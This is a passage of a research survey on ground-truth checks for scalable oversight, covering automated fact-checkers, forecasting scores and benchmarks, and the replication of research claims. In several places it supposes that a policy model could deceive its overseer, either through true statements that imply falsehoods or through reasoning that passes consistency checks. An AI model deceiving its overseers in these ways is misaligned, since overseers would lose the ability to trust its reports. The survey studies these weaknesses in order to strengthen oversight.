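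This whole family of checkers had weak results in Wang and colleagues' tests. The tests measured balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on supported sentences with its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. With the same small model, SAFE scored 53.5%, VeriScore 64.5% and ElementCheck 64.8%. ElementCheck beat VeriScore mainly because it gave a verdict on more sentences. With the best of five models, ElementCheck reached 70.4%.

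These figures are much lower than SAFE's 84% agreement on biographies, partly because a lenient checker can score well on plain agreement. A stripped-down ElementCheck that searched only once matched the labels on 79% of sentences in the main test set, most of which were supported, but caught just 16% of the unsupported ones. Letting it search again raised overall accuracy by less than three points, to 82%, but it caught 52% of the unsupported sentences. The denominator in the previous section's correction formula would be 0.11 for the first version and 0.41 for the second. If the true share of supported sentences were 10 percentage points higher in one model's answers than in another's, the first version would show a gap of about one point, and the second about four.

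*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, the long research reports that AI agents now write. Its checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, retrieves full documents instead of search snippets, generates follow-up questions about details, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. On the paper's own benchmark, it was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE and 14.3 points more accurate than a general research agent used as a checker. DeepFact-Eval is probably the most relevant of the new checkers for oversight, because verifying one claim in such a report can take a person hours.

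### When checkers and people disagree

| Checker | Result | Compared with | Cost or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% agreement | Majority of three people with web access | $0.02 and 40 seconds per answer |
| SAFE | 84% agreement | The same people | $0.49 and 29 minutes per answer |
| VeriScore | F1 of 0.84 | People reading the same search results | About 104 seconds per answer |
| VeriFastScore | 91.5% of labels correct | One researcher reading the same evidence | About 23 seconds per answer |
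| FactReasoner | F1 of 0.83 | Human labels based on Wikipedia | A comparison for every claim and passage |
| ElementCheck | 65–70% balanced accuracy | Labels from three benchmarks | 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer |
| DeepFact-Eval | 27.5 points above SAFE | Expert labels, revised after disputes | Several searches per claim, with a cheaper version for groups of claims |

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because their labels were judged differently. The people who judged VeriScore's labels asked only whether the search results supported a claim, so they would have counted a claim that repeated an error on the web as correctly labelled. Those who judged SAFE's labels could also consult other sources.

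Annotators also make mistakes, so the checker isn't always wrong when they disagree. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 facts that their annotators had marked unsupported and found that three of the labels were wrong, typically because the fact was on a Wikipedia page other than the person's own.

Experts do worse on harder material. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, with test claims whose answers were known hidden among the real ones. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four-fifths of these claims contained a planted error, so on a simple supported-or-not score, someone who rejected every claim would have done better. The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers, deciding each time whether to change the existing label. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden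 claims was 90.9%. On other datasets, the AI checker DeepFact-Eval scored close to the maximum, and Huang and colleagues attributed most of the remaining disagreements to differences in how people had labelled the claims.

The rise to 90.9% is the stronger evidence because the researchers planted the errors themselves and knew the answers, but it covers only the kinds of error they thought to plant. The explanation for the disagreements on other datasets is more tentative, and it favours the researchers' own checker. Relabelling only disputed cases also misses claims where the label and the checker agree but are both wrong. There is similar doubt about DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because the benchmark that scores it was revised partly in response to objections from AI checkers.

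In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) instead treated the human majority as correct. This is more reasonable in their case because the annotators had reference answers to short questions. In one comparison, giving an AI judge web search raised its agreement with people from 0.38 to 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without search, judges accepted too many wrong answers, sometimes to questions they could answer correctly themselves. The researchers sampled 100 of the remaining disagreements and attributed 23 to the judge misreading the question and 15 to incomplete evidence.

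### Where the check fails

**Missing and mistaken sources.** FActScore rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it checked only the page of an actor in the film. Web search fixes such errors, but it doesn't help with claims that nobody has written down in one place. Song and colleagues found that search tended to confirm sentences that read like an encyclopedia. It could not confirm that Japanese people before the Meiji era had encountered tigers as stuffed animals, because no result mentioned the two together. This puts even sound original synthesis at a disadvantage. Sources can also be wrong. One Wikipedia page that Min and colleagues examined contradicted itself, listing a single award for a director's debut film in a table and several in the text.

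Splitting an answer into separate claims usually preserves its meaning. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two researchers checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense alone. Those answers were about people, science and geography. Explanatory prose is harder to split faithfully. For example, one passage described unpredictable weather in rainforests, but VeriScore extracted the claim that *navigating* a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and marked it unsupported. Checking claims separately can also leave the link between them unverified. A checker can confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship and had a reputation as a great martial artist without finding any evidence that the win "solidified" that reputation.

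A biography can mislead readers even if every claim in it is true. For example, a biography of Ana Ruiz might read: "Ruiz left the firm in March 1970. In April, inspectors found cracks in the bridge." Both sentences may be true, and most readers will infer that she left because of the cracks. The biography never states this, so there is no such claim to extract and check. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit text with intentional or implicit deception. This is a serious gap for oversight, since a policy could deliberately mislead its overseer with statements that all pass the check. None of these studies measured how often true statements mislead in this way.

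Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that says she was excluded from the succession but never explains how she became queen. Its precision is high despite the omission. F1@K would barely penalize the omission either, because the metric's recall counts supported claims regardless of whether a reader needed them. One more minor fact about her childhood would offset the missing explanation in the score.

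If a model's false claim gets copied onto websites, a later search can return it as evidence for the same claim. None of the procedures described here checks who wrote a page or whether two pages are independent, so retrieving more sources may not help. In the FactReasoner example, where one passage supports the claim and a stronger one contradicts it, adding a reworded copy of the supporting passage raises the claim's probability from 0.32 to 0.64 and reverses the verdict. The method removes duplicate passages, but a paraphrase would count as new evidence. How often searches return models' false claims as evidence for themselves is unknown.

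Retrieval can therefore supply ground truth on whether each statement in a long answer matches what reliable sources have recorded. It works best for names, dates and events. Judgement is still needed to decide whether the answer includes what matters, connects its facts fairly and leaves the reader with a true picture. Researchers who use the check as an answer key need to separate the accuracy of individual statements from these other qualities, because otherwise an overseer who objected to the sentence about the cracks would be marked wrong for rejecting a true statement.

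## Forecasting questions that resolve later

An overseer has to judge a forecast before the evidence needed to check it exists, whereas the evidence for or against a claim in a biography usually exists already. But the forecast's eventual result doesn't depend on what experts believe or which pages a search engine returns.

### From question to resolution

A forecasting question has a title, a date, and criteria that name the source used to settle it. Forecasters can submit and change their probabilities until the question closes. Later, someone resolves the question by applying the criteria to the named source and recording a yes, a no or a number. If the source never publishes the figure, or the wording turns out to be ambiguous, the organisers annul the question and nobody gets a score for it.

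The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI forecasting bots. In the tournament that began in January 2026, a new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. One question was about the average US petrol price in April, and it resolved as $4.103 a gallon based on government figures. The organisers annulled 30 of the 327 questions.

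### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability of a yes, and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of a yes is q, the expected score is

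q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score should state the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Without the squaring, the score would reward overconfidence and so would not be proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, and the true chance were 0.7, an honest forecast would receive an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 only 0.30. Counting how often forecasts fall on the right side of 50% isn't proper either, since it gives 51% and 99% the same credit.

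Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts on average, but ranking forecasters by their scores can reward gambling. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that this happens when many questions depend on one event. Suppose every question in a benchmark depends on an election with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who answers as if one party were certain to win scores 0 if that party wins and 1 if it loses. That forecaster's expected score is worse, at 0.5, but they have an even chance of beating the honest one. A developer who tests many systems over the same period and keeps the top scorer may therefore select a system that gambled and got lucky.

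Calibration, a summary measure of how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information. A second forecaster, who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else, is more informative but looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won rather than 10%. The Brier score, for which lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster (0.0085) ahead of the first (0.0099).

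But the Brier score has its own distortion, because it gives much more weight to skill on even-odds questions than to skill on rare events. Suppose a test has 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on every even-odds question averages 0.125. One who answers 5% on every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions averages about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. Researchers who chose an overseer by its Brier score could therefore end up with one that is poor at judging rare disasters.

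### How many questions a comparison needs

Because one outcome is such a noisy measure of skill, telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes many outcomes.

Suppose that the true chance is 0.7 on every question, and that one forecaster always says 0.7 and another always says 0.6. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, a difference of 0.01. On any single question the difference is much larger and can go either way. If the answer is yes, the better forecaster wins by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. If it is no, the better forecaster loses by 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. The standard deviation of these swings is about 0.092, nine times the average difference. To have 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance that a real difference of this size comes out as statistically significant, researchers need

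n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 660

independent questions. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about 12% of the time. The required number rises with the inverse square of the forecaster's error, so if the second forecaster were off by 5 points instead of 10, it would take about 2,600 questions. An error of 20 points would take about 165.

This calculation assumes that both forecasters answer the same questions, so a surprising outcome affects both of their scores. If assisted and unassisted overseers answered different sets of questions, the experiment would need about 3,300 questions per group. Giving both groups the same questions, with different people in each group, requires far fewer questions.

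Real questions are also rarely independent. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for its human forecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. The forecasters kept their lead whichever way the undecided Alaska race went. But there were only 16 races, and a national swing towards one party would have moved many of them together.

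Even when questions are independent, the worse forecaster often wins a contest with few questions. In a simulation in the Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

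### Live questions and backtests

Researchers can run a live test, in which they ask about events that have not happened yet and wait, or a backtest, in which they give the system only information from before some past date and ask about events that have happened since. Nobody can know the answers in a live test, but the results take months, and by then developers may have replaced the model. A backtest gives results the same day, but information from after the chosen date can reach the system, a problem called leakage.

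The choice of questions can leak answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She died in 2022, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question with the answer no. But a model that knows the test is run in 2025 can deduce the answer without forecasting, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the question could not yet have resolved to yes. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions that could have resolved to any of their possible answers by the test date.

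Questions written from news reports after the event have a different bias, because news covers what happened. One such dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts in them.

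Search engines can also leak information from after the date limit. When Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to January–September 2024, it returned a page dated January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. A filter can remove pages like this one, but it can't easily correct the order of the results. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 ranked pages about the city's virology institute prominently, probably because the ranking reflected what people searched for during the pandemic. A model's training data may also include information from after its stated cutoff. When asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, after its stated cutoff, GPT-4o answered that it had no information. When the prompt gave it a later cutoff, it gave the correct date, though it may have guessed from earlier reports of the plan.

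Leakage would be especially harmful in an oversight experiment. If the policy has access to the outcome, it can argue more confidently than any real forecast would justify, and an overseer who trusts confident arguments will look skilled. An overseer who already knows the outcome doesn't need the arguments at all. Backtests are therefore a poor fit for human overseers, who lived through the events, unless the events were obscure.

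### Writing and resolving questions automatically

Live tests need a steady supply of new questions, and writing them well takes a lot of labour. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a FutureSearch system that uses language-model agents to do most of this work. One agent reads a starting text, usually a news article, searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions. Another adds exact resolution criteria. Others rate each question on quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it, and the system keeps only those with the top rating on all three. From 2,500 starting texts, it produced 14,073 questions and kept 1,499.

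The questions were due to resolve between October and December 2025. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each one in January 2026, and a fourth running on Claude Opus 4.5 gave its own judgment when they disagreed, which happened on 131 questions. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes per question. The system had made mistakes on four of them. It gave wrong yes-or-no answers to two and answered two that it should have annulled.

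From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the resolver is wrong 4.9% of the time (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and that 3.9% of the questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). They compare the annulment rate favourably with a historical rate of about 8% for human-written questions on Metaculus. The interval just includes 8%, so the automatic questions may need annulling as often as the human-written ones.

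The resolver's errors are systematic. Its agents struggle with databases, search forms and long PDF files, and with establishing that something obscure did not happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results about such an addition to mean that there had been none. Such mistakes would reward a forecaster who habitually says no to obscure questions.

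On the full set, Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.134, followed by GPT-5 with 0.149. Always answering 29%, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have scored 0.207. The resolver also ran mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, so the forecaster and resolver could share errors, a problem discussed in the section on scoring overseers. Shared errors probably don't explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead. With two wrong outcomes per 100 questions, it would have had to give the wrong outcome a probability about 38 percentage points higher than GPT-5 did, on average on those questions, to account for the whole gap.

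Gemini 3 Pro came out late in the test period, so the team gave it the web research that GPT-5 had done in October and a prompt stating the October date. Saving research lets later models be tested on old questions without a search engine that might reveal the answers, but the results still depend on what those models learned in training.

### How AI systems compare with the best human forecasters

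ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on live questions and compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half the questions in each round are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and half are dataset questions, based on regularly updated data such as share prices and conflict statistics. In January 2026 the superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

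By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI; 0.15 and 0.16 for two from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On an early ranking that used only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

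FutureEval compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters, or Pros, whom Metaculus selects for their track records. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If every question were yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, and −1.25 would mean about 1% lower.

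| Season | Bot team's score | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes (one-sided p = 0.00001) |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No (one-sided p = 0.247) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (two-sided p = 0.935) |

The last two p-values are not directly comparable, because only the Spring test was one-sided. A two-sided test, which also counts chance gaps in the bots' favour, would give about 0.49 for Spring. With 99 questions, the 95% interval for Spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which rules out a deficit anywhere near the one in 2025 but not a small lead for either side. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus notes that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

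Individual Pros still lead most individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in Spring, but only four did in Summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though Pros took six of the top ten places. Adding more bots to the bot team did not help, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, replied to the ForecastBench announcement eight days later in *Not So Fast*. The company objected that the human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. It also noted that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise tend to do better. Finally, it said that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, resemble dataset questions.

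The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that the human forecasts are old. The newest models haven't answered any of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the benchmark adjusts every score for question difficulty. The Institute says this extrapolation gets less reliable over time, and it describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

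Readers also have to be careful with the benchmark's published scores. On market questions, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August without any change to their forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traced the fall to a rescaling step that depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future* argued that it treats models unfairly by comparing a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which usually beats most of the crowd's members.

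Copying market prices is harder to rule out. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus estimated how much seeing the price improves scores. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models apparently got nearly all their skill on market questions from the price, and their changes to it slightly lowered their scores.

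Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Dominus describes the 442 as having done worse than the price they were shown, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer, more accurate, and therefore harder to beat. The two disputed entries came closest to significantly beating the market, Cassi's system with an uncorrected p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters with 0.017.

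Cassi's system uses the market price. Bastani and colleagues explain that when its forecast differs a lot from the price, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. The system still scored 5.7 points more than it would have by copying the price, so it seems to have added something beyond the price. The superforecasters also had the price, and at least one wrote that it looked about right.

FutureEval avoids several of these problems because the Pros are current, answer the same questions as the bots and can discuss each one. The organisers also hide the Pros' forecasts until the tournament ends, though both sides can presumably look at public prediction markets. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large leads in earlier seasons as evidence that humans were still ahead. Metaculus has since published the Spring and Summer results, in which that lead almost disappeared. FutureEval is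 therefore the stronger evidence that AI systems have roughly caught up, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. It provides no direct evidence about questions that take years to resolve.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he cautions that recent tournament successes are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests.

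### Why parity matters for oversight

There may no longer be people good enough at short-term forecasting to play the expert in a sandwiching experiment, but researchers can still use the actual outcome as the reference answer. They could have a strong model argue for its forecast, ask a weaker overseer for a probability, and score that probability against the outcome. A later section covers trials of people who forecast with AI assistants.

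The copying dispute affects the design of such an experiment. If the policy only repeats the market price, an overseer who can see that price loses nothing by ignoring the policy, so there is no capability gap to study. How much the policy improves on the market price is therefore more relevant than how it ranks against superforecasters.

The outcome of a forecast also doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound. A model may predict an election correctly because it misread a poll, and an overseer who pointed out the mistake would score worse on that question than one who missed it. Over hundreds of questions, sound objections should improve an overseer's average score, but we still couldn't tell from the outcomes which objections were sound.

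### Checking forecasts before they resolve

Researchers can compare a model's forecast with a prediction market's price before the question resolves. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. But a market price can't show that a model is better than the market, because any disagreement counts against the model until the question resolves.

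Consistency checks need no reference answer. If a model gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win and a 60% chance that somebody else will, at least one forecast is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules of this kind. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another concerns conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of one event on the assumption that another happens:

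P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B)

The forecaster answers each question separately, so it can't simply adjust one answer to fit another.

To measure how serious a violation is, the researchers imagine a trader betting against all the related forecasts at once. If the forecasts contradict each other, the trader can choose bets that make money whatever happens, and the size of the violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For an event with forecast a and its opposite with forecast b, this is

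V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

V is zero when a and b add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a V of about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give a V of about 0.06 because the same gap raises V more near certainty.

Among the models tested, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities but weak for some other rules. One likely reason is that some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten rules, including the one about opposites, but fails the rule about conditional forecasts because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The correlations come from a small number of models, and they may partly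 reflect stronger models being better at both arithmetic and forecasting.

Consistency became a weaker signal of accuracy when the researchers optimised for it. They built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove the trader's guaranteed profit. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules it was adjusting for, but not on the others, and were no more accurate. An overseer can therefore use inconsistency as a warning but should not take consistency as proof of quality, because a policy could pass every check while reasoning carefully from a false picture of the world or deliberately presenting one.

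Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 consistency checks built from questions that resolve by 2028. The researchers can score forecasters on these checks now and compare the scores with the forecasters' accuracy once the questions resolve.

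## Research claims that can be rerun or compared with later results

Unlike an election forecast, which is settled by a single result, a research claim can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a study reports that children who sleep longer do better on memory tests. A second team can rerun the original code on the original data to see whether it gets the same numbers, and it can repeat the study with new children. Even if both attempts succeed, sleep may not improve memory. Children from richer families might sleep longer and also score higher for other reasons, which would produce the same pattern in every sample.

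Researchers now use "reproduction" for rerunning a study's analysis on the same data and "replication" for repeating the study with new data. The terms used to be looser, and the best-known replication project, from 2015, has "reproducibility" in its title. There is no standard procedure for checking whether a study's conclusion is true.

### How often reproduction and replication succeed

Much of the recent evidence comes from SCORE, a US government programme that sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018.

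Reproduction ought to be nearly automatic, but the materials are often missing. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and got it from the authors of only 24%. For another 37 papers, they could rebuild the dataset from its original sources. They tested 145 papers in all. About 53% gave exactly the published numbers, and 72% came at least close, with effects within 15% and p-values within 0.05. Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared:

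| What the team had | Exact match | At least close |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Source data only | 11% | 38% |

A failed reproduction may therefore mean the instructions were incomplete, not that the paper was wrong. Sharing also varies by field. Data were available for 54% of political science papers and 3% of education papers, so a set of reproducible papers would overrepresent fields where sharing is common.

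Another part of SCORE tested how much results depend on the analyst. At least five people independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers in whatever way they thought best. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found nearly the same effect size.

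Replication succeeds less often than reproduction. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 psychology studies. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, and the average effect was half as large in the replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 164 papers from SCORE. By the usual standard of a significant result in the original direction, 49% succeeded. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

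Replication rates depend on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the old and new evidence, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The lowest came from counting a replication as successful only if the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. Anyone who scores overseers against replications has to pick a definition before seeing the results.

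A replication rate of 49% also doesn't mean that 49% of the claims are true. Let t be the share of claims that describe a real effect, and w the chance that a replication detects a real effect. A claim with no effect behind it passes by luck about 2.5% of the time, because a 5% significance test splits its false alarms between two directions. Then

replication rate = tw + 0.025(1 − t)

The SCORE replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. If they detected real effects at that rate, a replication rate of 49.3% implies that 48% of the claims are real and that almost every failed replication involves a false claim. But published effects tend to be too large, and smaller effects are harder to detect, so the detection rate may be lower. If it is 70%, then 69% of the claims are real, and 41% of the failed replications missed a real effect. An experiment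 that used failed replications as labels would then penalise overseers for correctly accepting the claims behind those missed effects. Successful replications are better labels, since at least 97% of them would reflect real effects at either detection rate.

The formula does not account for effects that differ between settings, as some apparently do. About 10% of the papers gave a significant result in the opposite direction, roughly four times the share expected by chance even if every claim were false.

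People can partly predict which claims will replicate. The Center for Open Science reports that two SCORE teams collected predictions, one through structured group discussion and the other through prediction markets, and that their best measures were right about 76% and 78% of the time. Three automated methods were not consistently effective, but they came from a programme that began in 2019, so their results are weak evidence about current language models.

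### Turning reproduction into a score

CORE-Bench, which Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results. An agent gets a paper's code and data, installs the required software, runs the code and answers questions about the output. The 270 tasks are based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. An agent passes a task only if all its answers are right. Some code gives slightly different results each time it runs, so the team ran it three times to set a range of acceptable answers.

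The best agent in 2024 passed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with automatic grading and 95% once the team corrected grading errors by hand. Most of its apparent failures were therefore grading errors, a common problem once an agent nears the maximum score.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is harder because the agent has to rebuild the experiments in a machine learning paper from the text, without the authors' code. The original authors helped write a rubric for each of the 20 papers. Each rubric is a tree of requirements that ends in small pass-or-fail items. The 8,316 items in total cover whether the code is correct, whether it ran and whether the results match the paper. The score for each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. If a branch has two items with weights of 3 and 1,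 and only the first passes, the branch scores 75%. An agent can therefore earn many of the marks without reproducing the paper's main result.

A language model grades each attempt for about $66, while an expert would need tens of hours. The model's F1 score against expert grades was 0.83. The best agent at launch scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs reached 41% after 48 hours. The agents' scores come from models that developers have since replaced, so they are at best a lower bound on what agents can do in 2026.

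Both benchmarks treat the published result as the right answer, so the sleep study could pass either kind of test despite its mistaken conclusion. Easy reproduction would still help an overseer because it could expose invented or miscalculated numbers in a policy's research report. The overseer would then have to judge the design and the interpretation.

### Predicting results before they are known

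Several groups have tested whether a judge can predict how an experiment will turn out. The judge reads about competing ideas and picks the better one before anyone has shown which it is. An overseer of AI research would have to make similar judgments.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test of this kind from AI conference papers. Each item describes a goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and two methods of achieving it. The judge must pick the method that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Annotators checked 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one method published after the training data for GPT-4.1 ended in June 2024. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers, it got 77% of the test pairs right.

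Without that training, leading models scored about 50% even with the search tool, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. But the models may have had some ability to judge the ideas that this score didn't show. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%. A model that gave inconsistent answers on a fifth of the pairs and still scored 52% would be right on 65% of the rest.

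The researchers also asked 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five experts per pair. The majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the human score to 27. With so few pairs, each score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgement. But if experts really do no better than chance on such questions, the answer key for a sandwiching experiment has to come from experimental results rather than expert opinion.

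Most of the answers in this test came from the tables in the papers, not from rerunning the experiments. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so a judge might do well by recognising which idea was the researchers' own. Wen and colleagues checked for many shortcuts, including a preference for newer or longer ideas, and attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas to see whether the system would favour them. The system mostly passed these checks, though Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out that it relies on some superficial feature.

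A cleaner test used 33 comparisons from unpublished work, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system got 21 right (63.6%), but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and tied each comparison to a single benchmark. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% with no special training. A model had to choose correctly with the ideas shown in each order, so random guessing would score 25%.

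However, the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the main test didn't really measure how well the models predict future results, and many of the results may have been in GPT-5's training data. On a separate test of newer results from other fields, GPT-5 scored 46.0% and the best small model 49.1%. Mule and colleagues also found that most of their trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One model sometimes gave "more recent" as a reason for its choice, even though the descriptions included no dates.

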